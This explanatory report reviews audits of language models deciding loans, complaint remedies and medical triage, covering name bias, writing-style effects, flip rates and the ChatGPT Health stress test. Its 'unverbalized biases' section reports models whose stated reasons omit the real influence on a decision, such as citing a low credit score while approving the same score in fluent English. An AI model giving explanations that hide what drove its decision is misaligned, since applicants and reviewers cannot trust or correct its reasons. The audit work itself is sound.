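Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment with instructions is closer to something that could go wrong at a bank. They had a second model search for instructions that would lower approvals for Black names without mentioning race. The most effective one told Gemma to judge applicants partly by whether their names and regions resembled those of successful past borrowers. Gemma then approved 38% of applicants with White names and 10% of those with Black names. Another instruction that mentioned names produced a gap of 22 points, and the two that didn't produced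 gaps of 8 and 2 points. Much of the effect therefore came from telling the model to use the name. Even so, a lender could write something similar without intending to discriminate, for example by asking for applicants who fit the profile of its best customers.

### What an audit of decisions can miss

Llama-3.1-8B passed Tripathy and Buckmann's audit, which swapped names, but had the widest gaps in the neighbourhood audit. The two audits' prompts differed in several ways, including whether they gave a credit score. A clean result therefore applies only to the model, prompt and feature tested. An audit that swaps names can't rule out that the model reacts to neighbourhood or writing style. A lender needs to run the audit with its own prompt and complete files, and repeat it whenever the prompt or model changes.

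Auditors also need to look at more than approvals. Some of the models described here showed little or no racial gap in approvals but gave different interest rates or reasons for refusal depending on the applicant's race, and one often failed to answer when the applicant was Black.

Tripathy and Buckmann want regulators to require tests of a model's internals as well. Such tests could show a lender that a model might stop treating applicants equally under a new prompt. But an internal signal that never affects an output harms no applicant, and any model that can read a name will represent it somehow. Testing outputs under many plausible prompts checks for the same weakness more directly. Most lenders that use a model through a commercial service can test only its outputs, because they have no access to its internals.

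## Experiments that change only the wording of loan applications and complaints

To test whether a model reacts to how an applicant writes, researchers keep the person and the finances the same and change only the language or layout of the text.

### Fluent English in loan applications

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built 2,500 synthetic loan applications, each a short letter giving the applicant's job, income, credit score, debts and reason for borrowing. Seven models released in 2025 acted as the loan officer, reasoning step by step about each application before approving or rejecting it.

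This audit used a language model to generate its list of possible biases, whereas most audits start from a list of suspected ones. OpenAI's o3 read 30 of the applications and suggested features that might sway a biased person. Automatic checks removed duplicates and features that were hard to change without changing something else, which left 152. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two versions of an application, one with the feature and one without. The researchers compared the decisions with McNemar's test and used a stricter threshold for significance because they tested so many features.

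Gemma 3 12B's approval rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for applications in flawless English than for those with frequent grammatical errors. The difference was 4.8 points for Gemma 3 27B and 2.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two Gemma models also approved formally written applications more often than casually written ones, by 3.3 and 4.4 points. The study reports neither effect for GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B or Claude Sonnet 4.

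These are net figures, and many more decisions flipped. For Gemma 3 12B, the reported p-value implies that about 220 of the 2,191 pairs tested for fluency flipped, roughly 150 in favour of the fluent version and 70 in favour of the one with errors. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and answered each version once, so many of these flips may be random variation that would also appear between two runs of the same text. But random variation is as likely to favour one version as the other, so it can't plausibly explain why nearly 80 more flips favoured the fluent version.

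Frequent errors in a letter are a much bigger change than an occasional typo, so the result applies best to people who struggle with written English. The result for tone is less clear because the facts can change along with the tone. In the published example, the casual applicant wants $73,937 to "take a nice vacation", while the formal one wants the same sum for a holiday with family, a factual difference that a loan officer might not care about.

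The effect sizes that Arcuschin and colleagues report may be exaggerated, although they describe them as lower bounds because their strict threshold suppresses borderline findings. The threshold hides weak effects but doesn't shrink the ones that pass. Reporting only the effects that pass usually exaggerates their size, and so does stopping a test early once the evidence looks strong, as the researchers did for both Gemma models. There is better evidence that the preference for fluent English exists. When the researchers repeated the whole search five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found this preference in four runs and never found the opposite.

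### Influences that the stated reasons leave out

The researchers were looking for what they call unverbalized biases, which are influences on a decision that the model doesn't give as a reason. A feature must meet two conditions to count. Changing it must shift decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and the model must rarely cite it when the decision flips:

(flipped pairs in which the model cites the feature) / (all flipped pairs) ≤ 0.3

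Dismissing a feature as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but merely repeating it from the application does not. GPT-5-mini checked for citations and agreed with human judges on 84 of 100 test cases. In most of its mistakes, it marked a citation where the humans found none.

Gemma 3 12B cited the quality of the applicant's English in only 1.0% of the pairs where its decision flipped. Some of these omissions are correct, because the English wasn't the reason when a decision flipped by chance. But flips in favour of fluent English outnumbered flips the other way by about 35% of all flips, so a model that cited the English whenever it made the difference would have done so in about a third of the pairs.

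In one pair, a dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584 asked for $3,064 to pay legal expenses. Gemma 3 12B rejected the version with grammatical errors, with the explanation that the credit score was "simply too low". It approved the fluent version, which had the same score, with the explanation that the applicant had few debts and a stable profession. The difference in this one pair could be due to chance, but it shows that a reviewer can learn little from the explanation. A score of 584 is low, so an underwriter who read only the rejection would find nothing wrong with it. The applicant would conclude that the score needs to improve, although the model approved the same score in a better-written letter.

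A reviewer can check whether the model's stated reasons are true and relevant, but that won't reveal an influence the model didn't mention. To find it, the reviewer has to run the model again with the grammar corrected. Using a model trained to reason at length may not help either. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct share a base model, and only QwQ had extra training in reasoning, but the search found three unmentioned influences in each.

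The search also excludes any influence, however large, that a model's responses openly cite. When the researchers tried the English test on hiring decisions, fluent English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, and 79% of the model's responses cited it. That effect is far larger than any hidden effect on loans. A lender that used only this method would miss it, so an audit should record every influence first and then note which ones the responses cite.

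The unmentioned effects of gender and ethnicity all favoured women and minorities, unlike the gaps in the mortgage audits. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher for applicants described as belonging to an ethnic minority. The two kinds of study used different models and prompts, so neither shows which groups language models favour in general.

### The layout of a loan file

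Many applicants fill in a form rather than write a letter, and the lender's software turns the fields into text for the model. The same record might become "age is 32, sex is female" or "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested such formats on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. They used ten open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, including two trained on financial text.

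The best format depended on the model and the country. On the Ghanaian records, Gemma-2-9b-it did best with short clauses such as "age is 32", and Llama-3-70B-Instruct did best with full sentences. On the German records, the two finance models did best with plain lists and very short sentences. On the American records, Gemma-2-27b-it was the strongest model in every format except full sentences. The researchers also corrected misspelled field names when they wrote the full sentences, so the formats differed in more than layout.

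The models were still not good at the task. The paper is inconsistent about whether any of them beat logistic regression, a simple statistical method, when given no example cases, but any advantage was modest. Many of the models gave nearly every applicant the same answer. Adding two to eight solved examples to the prompt improved performance and left only modest differences between formats.

The study also reports gender gaps, measured as the difference in approval rates between men and women who deserved a loan, but these are too noisy to interpret because each test set contained only about 120 to 290 people. A program that guessed at random had a gap of 35 points on the American records and 38 on the German ones. The language models' gaps were smaller than that. With the American records in JSON, a standard data format, the gap was 17 points for Gemma-2-27b-it, 13 for Gemma-2-9b-it and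 3 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. With the German records, FinMA-7B-full, one of the finance models, had a gap of 16 points. Llama-3-8B had no gap in any country, but this doesn't show that it was fair, because a program that refused everybody also had no gap.

Azime and colleagues also estimated how much each field contributed to the answer. In the two American cases they show, the loan's reference number strongly influenced it. They regard this analysis as inconclusive, but a lender can easily avoid the risk by leaving reference numbers out of the prompt.

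The paper measures performance over whole datasets, so it can't show how many applicants would get a different decision in a different format.

### Splitting the variation into facts, phrasing and chance

A model's answers should vary when the facts vary, so the total amount of variation isn't informative. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, first posted in June 2025, divide it into three parts. For an answer v, a set of facts I and a particular phrasing p of those facts,

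Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

The first term is the variation between the average answers for different facts. The second is the variation between phrasings of the same facts, and the third is the variation between repeated answers to identical text. Dividing each term by the total gives its share of the variation. For decisions that fall into categories, such as loan approvals, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, another measure of unpredictability. Variance is easier to follow, though, and can still be used if "approve" counts as 1 and "deny" as 0.

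In an invented example, a strong applicant has a 90% chance of approval with one phrasing and 70% with another, and a weak applicant has 30% and 10%. The total variance in the decisions is 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from the facts, 0.01 from the phrasing and 0.15 from chance. Phrasing can therefore account for a small share of the variance, here 4%, and still change each applicant's chance of approval by 20 points.

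The shares also depend on the test cases. If the applicants differ widely, the facts will account for most of the variation in any reasonable model's decisions. The shares are therefore most useful for comparing models on the same cases.

Kunievsky and Evans used the method to compare five models on questions requiring a numerical estimate, in areas such as personal finance and health. They changed the facts in each question, such as an income, and paraphrased the question by translating it through several languages and back into English. The facts accounted for about 20% of the variation in the answers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 50% for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B. Most of the variation in the two small models' answers was random, partly because they ran at a temperature of 1.

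The three larger models also reacted more to phrasing than the small ones. Kunievsky and Evans suggest that these models respond more to the whole text, including the parts that don't matter. These questions aren't loan decisions, so the percentages don't apply to lending, but the results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model will ignore wording.

### Consumer complaints in 36 social styles

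In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (November 2026), Priest took real complaints about financial firms from a public American database and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrite every complaint in all 36 styles. The styles covered every combination of two ages, three settings (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status.

Three systems then chose a remedy for each version: no action, a correction that involves no money, or a payment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each judged the versions it had written. The third system, Jev, from the company TypeSafe, judged both sets. It outputs a probability for each remedy instead of text. To compare it fairly with the GPT models, Priest set a cut-off on its probability of payment so that it chose payment for the same share of complaints as they did.

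Priest explored 2,000 complaints first, then registered the hypotheses publicly and tested them once on 1,000 new complaints. This protects against a common error in audits, searching through many comparisons and reporting the ones that look striking by chance.

Complaints written in the style of someone older, college-educated or of higher status got slightly better remedies, while an urban, suburban or rural setting made no detectable difference. The largest gap in payment rates on the new complaints was 0.47 percentage points, when GPT-4o-mini favoured the college-educated style. When Priest pooled all 3,000 complaints, the same model's gap between high-status and low-status styles was 0.84 points. That gap is small, but payments are rare, so the low-status versions were about 8% less likely to get one.

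Individual decisions varied more. Given the same complaint in two styles, GPT-4o-mini made different decisions about payment 3.8% of the time, GPT-5-mini 6.3% and Jev 2.6% to 3.3%. Across all 36 styles, GPT-4o-mini's decision changed at least once for 14.6% of complaints and GPT-5-mini's for 22.9%. GPT-5-mini's rewrites probably don't explain its higher figures, since Jev's decisions varied less on the same texts.

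Some of this variation would occur even if the wording stayed the same. When GPT-4o-mini judged identical texts again two days later, it chose a different remedy in 2.8% of cases, even at temperature 0. Subtracting that figure from 3.8% would be misleading, because it also counts changes between no action and a correction. The effect of wording alone must be somewhat smaller than the reported figures, but the study doesn't show by how much.

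Priest also measured how much different factors contributed to the variation in Jev's probability of payment between versions of the same complaint. The effect of social style that was consistent across both sets of rewrites accounted for only 1.6% of this variation. The model used to write each version accounted for 47%, and the order of the options and rerun noise together accounted for 12%. Most of the rest came from the particular wording of each version. Many people now ask a chatbot to polish a complaint before they send it, and their choice of chatbot may affect the outcome more than the social background their own writing suggests.

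### What a 4% flip rate means when payments are rare

A flip rate of 3.8% sounds low, but few complaints get a payment in the first place. Suppose that a share r of the complaints gets a payment in each style and that a share d of the pairs disagree. In half of those disagreements, the first version gets the payment and the second does not. Both versions therefore get it in a share r − d/2 of all pairs. If a complaint gets a payment in one style, the chance that it also gets one in another style is

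(r − d/2) / r = 1 − d/(2r)

For GPT-4o-mini, r is 8.6% and d is 3.8%, so the chance is 1 − 3.8/17.2, or 78%. The other systems' figures give:

| System | Complaints paid (r) | Pairs that disagree (d) | Chance of keeping a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 72% |
| Jev, on GPT-4o-mini's rewrites | 8.6% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Jev, on GPT-5-mini's rewrites | 11.4% | 2.6% | 89% |

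More than a quarter of the people GPT-5-mini awarded money to would have been refused if they had written in a different style. A change of style was much less likely to help people who had been refused. With GPT-4o-mini, the chance that a refused complaint would have received a payment if written in another style was d / (2(1 − r)), or about 2%.

For comparison, suppose a lottery paid 8.6% of complaints at random. If r is the share paid, two independent draws would disagree on 2r(1 − r) of the complaints, or 15.7%. An auditor who reported that the draws agreed 84% of the time would make the lottery sound fairly reliable, although a complaint paid in the first draw would have only an 8.6% chance of being paid in the second. For rare outcomes such as payments, or emergency referrals in medicine, an auditor should report the chance that a case keeps the outcome as well as the flip rate.

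Rewording a complaint may sometimes have removed a payment that the complainant should not have had. Nobody knows the right remedy for these complaints. The instructions stated that only about 3% end in a payment, and every system awarded payments far more often than that. Still, whenever rewording changed the decision without changing the facts, at least one of the two decisions was wrong.

### Whether the rewrites kept the facts

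Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2 checked Priest's rewrites by comparing 1,440 of GPT-4o-mini's versions with the originals. When Priest deliberately altered the facts to test them, they caught 99% and 98% of the alterations, respectively. They agreed much less about the ordinary rewrites. Claude flagged a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of them and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but only 1.8% were flagged by both. These rates therefore don't establish how often the rewrites really changed the facts.

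In a more informative test, Priest dropped every rewrite that either model flagged or in which a dollar amount had changed. Among the complaints checked this way, the share of pairs that disagreed fell only from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.3% to 3.0% for Jev. Altered facts therefore seem to explain little of the instability, although there were only 40 of these complaints and the margin of error for Jev was wide.

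The style differences are less realistic. Language models wrote them to imitate how an older or less educated person might write, and real people vary more. The study also didn't test dialects or non-native English, the features most closely tied to ethnicity and national origin.

### Changing a fact that should matter

As positive controls, Priest had GPT-4o-mini change the facts of 200 complaints. One version added a documented error by the bank that had cost the customer a specific sum. Another made the problem the customer's own fault.

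All three systems responded in the right direction. On a scale where no action is 0, a correction is 1 and a payment is 2, the documented error raised the average remedy by 1.17 with GPT-4o-mini, 0.89 with GPT-5-mini and 0.76 with Jev. Blaming the customer lowered it by 0.30 to 0.41. The gap in average remedy between these two versions was 49 times the largest gap between writing styles for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

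These ratios show that the systems respond to the content of the complaints, but they are weak evidence that a particular person gets a consistent answer. The style gap is an average in which flips in opposite directions cancel, so the ratio can be very large even when many decisions flip. GPT-5-mini, for example, had by far the best ratio and also the highest flip rate.

A positive control is more useful when the auditor counts individual cases. The documented error improved GPT-4o-mini's remedy for 89% of the complaints but GPT-5-mini's for only 69%. Some of the remaining complaints must already have been getting a payment, so their remedy could not improve. But GPT-5-mini normally awarded a payment for only about 11% of complaints, so it probably also failed to improve the remedy in response to the new evidence in a fair number of cases.

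### Why group gaps and flips need separate figures

If b pairs favour one group's style, c pairs favour the other's and N is the number of pairs, then

group gap = (b − c) / N  
flip rate = (b + c) / N

If GPT-4o-mini judged 10,000 complaints, each written in both a college-educated and a high-school style, and its overall flip rate applied to this comparison, its decision would differ between the two versions of 380 complaints. With a 0.47-point gap in payment rates, about 213 of those flips would favour the college-educated style and 167 the high-school style. An audit of average payment rates would find a difference of about 47 payments and miss the other 333 or so flips. The flip rate would count all 380 but wouldn't show that more of them favour the college-educated style.

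The harms also differ, because the lean adds to the disadvantages of people who already have less education or money, while the other flips can affect anyone, depending on the phrase they happen to choose. A company that fixes one problem may leave the other untouched, as happened with Priest's attempted remedy.

### Rewriting every complaint in one style

GPT-4o-mini's gaps seemed to come mostly from how the complaints were written. Vocabulary, grammar, politeness and similar features were statistically linked to four to seven times as much of its education and status gaps as content was. So Priest took 500 of the complaints, each in all 36 styles, and had the model rewrite every version in plain, neutral and polite English before choosing a remedy.

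On the scale from 0 to 2, GPT-4o-mini's education gap fell from 0.031 to 0.002, and its gap between high and low status fell from 0.024 to 0.003. The model kept almost all of its sensitivity to the facts in the positive controls. The reductions are somewhat uncertain because a repeat on 100 complaints was too small to confirm them.

The same rewriting did not work for Jev. Jev slightly favoured the older and college-educated styles before the rewriting, and afterwards it favoured the younger and less educated ones by nearly as much. This may be partly because the rewritten texts still contained traces of the original vocabulary. A company that adopted this fix because of the GPT-4o-mini result could introduce a new bias in a different system, so it would have to repeat the audit with the rewriting in place.

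Individual decisions became hardly any steadier. The average difference between the remedies for two versions of a complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138 with GPT-4o-mini, which could be chance, and did not improve with Jev. Priest's explanation is that the standard version is itself a new paraphrase, so two people with the same complaint still end up with slightly different texts, and those differences still affect the model's decisions.

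The rewriting can also distort a complaint. At least one of the two checking models found a change of fact that could affect the remedy in 6.5% of the standardised texts, though both found one in only 0.2%. The standardised texts were also less emotional, which matters because distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable and needs help. Priest recommends using the standardised version only as input to the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

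Finally, Priest tried rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and taking the majority decision. This tripled the cost and reduced the share of pairs in which GPT-4o-mini's decisions about payment differed from 4.1% to 3.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

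## Tests of health chatbots as products and with real users

A health app adds hidden instructions, safety filters and a chat window to the language model it runs on. Its users decide what to type and whether to follow the reply. The rewording experiments left out most of this because the researchers sent prewritten cases straight to a model.

### The ChatGPT Health stress test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health feature within its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began the test reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They sent it 960 messages through its web interface over three days. It ran on a version of GPT-5 mini.

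The researchers wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They tested each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, covering every combination of two races and two sexes, with or without an obstacle to care (such as poor insurance), and with or without a comment about the symptoms (such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious). ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians on the team set the answer key. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

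In the best-known result, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses). All 64 responses concerned only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

| Emergency | Information given | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | Symptoms, history and test results | 13 of 16 |
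| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms, history and test results | 5 of 16 |

In all 33 cases, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its explanations for the asthma case mentioned a warning sign, slightly raised carbon dioxide, but then described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

The researchers later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department all 128 times. Adding these responses to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. A reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* made a similar point and added that 960 messages are not 960 separate tests if most of the variations don't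 affect the answer.

ChatGPT Health also over-triaged 65% of the cases that patients could safely have managed at home. It mostly advised these patients to book an appointment and sent none of them to the emergency department.

Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test was too small to rule out a serious disparity. Among cases that needed care within 48 hours, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of the Black patients and 14.3% of the white patients. The data are compatible with a gap anywhere from 8 percentage points in favour of Black patients to 14 points against them. In the ketoacidosis case with test results, it under-triaged four of the eight Black patients and one of the eight white patients, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 28% of the time. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*,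 the messages stated race only when the patient was Black, so the comparison is between a racial label and no label.

### Whether a friend's opinion is irrelevant

Of the variations, only the comments about symptoms had a significant effect, and only in the borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two answers. The recommendation shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a comment and 32 of 240 with one. Psychologists call this influence anchoring.

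Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7. The odds of a shift are the number of responses that shifted divided by the number that didn't, so the raw figures give a smaller ratio:

(32/208) / (8/232) ≈ 4.5

The larger number comes from a statistical model that allows for recommendations being easier to shift in some vignettes than in others. It is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. In plain percentages, which are easier to interpret, a comment raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

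The researchers never submitted the same message twice, so they didn't directly measure rerun noise. But among messages without a comment, the recommendations shifted only 3.3% of the time, even though the messages differed in race, sex and obstacles to care. Rerun noise was therefore probably low in these cases and is unlikely to explain the rise to 13.3%.

The paper's abstract attributes the shifts to relatives and friends who played down the symptoms, but according to its methods section, some of the comments raised a false alarm instead. This may be why the shifts went almost equally in both directions, with 21 of the 40 towards less urgent care. Of the 32 recommendations that shifted after a comment, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

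A friend's opinion has some relevance, because someone who has sat with the patient may have noticed slurred speech or a grey face, which a doctor would want to know. But "my friend said it's nothing serious" gives a conclusion without the observations behind it, so it is weak evidence. Suppose friends say this in 60% of emergencies and 80% of other cases (invented figures). An estimated 50% chance of an emergency would then fall to 43% after the comment. That is still far above the 2% at which a visit becomes worthwhile if a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a needless visit.

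A comment this weak should not lead anyone with a possible emergency to stay home. It might reasonably decide between two acceptable options, which is mostly what happened here. The anchoring result is good evidence that ChatGPT Health was sensitive to other people's opinions, but weak evidence that this would have harmed patients.

### A crisis banner that depended on blood tests

The same study contains a clearer example of sensitivity to irrelevant information. ChatGPT Health can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the American suicide and crisis line. In one scenario, a 27-year-old reported suicidal thoughts and had thought of a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results.

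Normal blood tests don't make a suicidal person safe. The two versions also differed in some wording, so the tests may not have caused the change, but none of the differences should have removed the banner. In another scenario, the banner appeared more often with the test results (16 times out of 16) than without them (7 out of 16).

The banner never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes, which covered seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts in two versions each. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted because the banner was more likely to appear when patients had not identified a method. Under the supplement's classification, it appeared at least once for three of the eight vignettes without a method and one of the six with a method. These numbers are too small to establish an inversion, but they show that the banner was unreliable.

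The written advice can be acceptable even when the banner is missing. In the 27-year-old's case, every response recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the answer key accepted. Because the banner is part of the product, researchers who tested only the underlying model would not have caught its absence.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The company designed it for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, but the study required one recommendation after one message. Healthcare Brew (2026) also notes that OpenAI had earlier said the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

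The objection about follow-up questions is strong for the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, because the test required ChatGPT Health to choose an answer even if it would normally have asked for more information. The objection is weaker for the crisis banner, because someone who mentions suicide should not have to answer another question before seeing a helpline.

It is also unclear how many people had access to the product the researchers tested. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says that about 40 million people a day were using the tool, but OpenAI's spokesperson said that only a limited number had access. The larger figure probably counts everyone who asks ChatGPT about health. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that a wider release to American users began in July, so the January results describe an early version.

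### How the answer format changes the result

Before publication, one of the journal's reviewers objected that real users don't make a chatbot choose a letter. The researchers replied that a fixed format made the answers reproducible, and they acknowledged the limitation in the paper. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format mattered. The first version of their paper, from March 2026, attributed the triage failures to the format rather than the models. The revised version makes a narrower claim because a second experiment partly contradicted the first.

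In the first experiment, the researchers wrote their own asthma case and asked five models about it, 25 times with a forced letter and 25 times in free text. This is how often each model recommended emergency care:

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
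| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

When asked for a letter, three of the models changed a correct recommendation to a dangerous one, even though the patient's symptoms were the same in both formats.

The second experiment used the original 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, sex, comments and obstacles to care. Six models answered them in four formats. A physician checked the patient-style rewrites and had eight of the 60 (about 13%) replaced because they changed the content or the apparent urgency. Automatic checks rejected a similar share of rewrites in Alkaeed and colleagues' study.

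| Format | Correct overall | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, forced letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original message, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient-style message, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, forced letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, free text made the results worse. When the models had to answer with a letter, all six sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department every time, whether or not the message included test results. When they answered in free text and the patient-style message gave only symptoms, they did so in 3 to 6 of 12 responses, depending on which of two judges scored them.

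Both judges were language models that had to convert each answer into a letter. A typical answer told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges often scored this as C, "within 24 to 48 hours", because the scale has no letter for "today". In the patient-style format, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage was a C.

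About 60% of the free-text answers were conditional in this way, and 37% asked the patient at least one question. A single-letter answer can't show that a patient with a home meter who followed such advice could reach hospital in time, or that someone who stopped reading after the first line might not.

The rise from 17% to 50% therefore reflects changes in both the advice and how it was scored. Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't fully separate the two, because each format produced a new response. They could have partly separated them by asking the judges to score the written explanations that accompanied the original forced letters.

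Format doesn't explain the asthma failure. When the message gave only symptoms, the six models recommended emergency care in 4 of 12 responses with the original format and even less often with the other three formats. One physician who reviewed some of the answers thought the emergency label was too strict for this patient, but three physicians wrote the answer key from clinical guidelines, so the models may share a real weakness here.

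The team tested several companies' underlying models but not ChatGPT Health itself. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes in their plain version. This is the closest comparison with the 17%, but it is based on only four responses.

An instruction to answer with a letter changes the text a model receives but not the patient's facts, so the test's own format is an input perturbation. Here it changed the measured rate of missed emergencies by up to 33 points, while a friend's comment changed recommendations in borderline cases by 10 points. A rewording experiment that uses only one answer format can't show whether its flips would occur in another. Differences in format also make studies harder to compare, since Gourabathina and colleagues got very different triage advice from the same models when they switched from free text to yes-or-no answers.

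### Psychiatric emergencies and newer models

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for emergencies. The main test ran in March 2026, and a check with a different format followed in April. The models came from eight companies and included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model received 112 invented cases, split equally among four levels of urgency, and answered each one by choosing a letter.

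The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8% to 15.9%. In all 23, they recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. When asked, they rated their confidence as high every time, so a user would have had no warning.

Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended care that was too urgent, and the models over-triaged 80% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week. This makes the low rate of missed emergencies less impressive, since a program that sent everybody to hospital would miss none. Models that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more. Some of the disagreement over less urgent cases may reflect real uncertainty, because two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

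Unlike the ChatGPT Health researchers, this team measured rerun noise by sending each message to the models two more times, and the answers were almost the same. They also had a different language model write the messages from the same case notes, which changed average accuracy by only 0.8 points. When they removed the definitions of the letters and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the models recognised 96% of emergencies, compared with 94% in the main test.

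These checks are reassuring about the overall results but less so about individual patients, because average accuracy can change by just 0.8 points even when many answers flip between right and wrong, if the flips cancel out. The messages were also unusually complete. Their median length was 564 words, and the researchers required them to contain every fact needed for the right answer, whereas a distressed person may write two lines.

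The team also tested the models directly rather than the products built on them. Products can differ greatly on the same cases. Weilnhammer and colleagues note that OpenEvidence, another medical AI product, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the benchmark where ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52%.

More recent models still miss some serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots with questions about respiratory problems. In high-risk scenarios, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than needed in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11.

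### The Oxford experiment with 1,298 people

In all of these tests, researchers or another model wrote the messages to the chatbot. Bean and colleagues instead recruited 1,298 people in Britain between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine they had the symptoms in one of ten scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice.

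When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

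The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of the conversations, or about 69% on average. The rate of identifying a relevant condition therefore fell by roughly 26 points when users rather than researchers described the case, and by at least another 34 points between the model's reply and the user's final answer. A model completely insensitive to wording could have recovered only part of the first drop.

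The scoring may somewhat exaggerate the gap in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition on the list was relevant, which favors longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. But participants also chose poorly among the conditions the models suggested. About 34% of those suggestions were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions participants finally listed.

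The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. This is a different problem from wording, because facts are missing.

Bean and colleagues present the two conversations about a brain haemorrhage as an extreme case of inconsistent answers, but they are also a case of missing information. One participant didn't mention that the pain began suddenly, although the scenario had told both participants this. GPT-4o's advice to lie down was still dangerous, and a good triage nurse would have asked how quickly the pain began. The model failed mostly by not asking, which a typo test would not have detected.

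According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI responded that the Oxford study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems. This is a fair objection to relying on the exact percentages, since all three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but that alone would not show that people make better decisions with them. The participants were also acting, whereas someone with a real headache knows how it started but may be too frightened or ill to describe it well.

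### Why benchmarks and simulated users missed the problem

Companies often test medical models on exam questions, so Bean and colleagues collected 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% needed to pass. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the corresponding scenario right.

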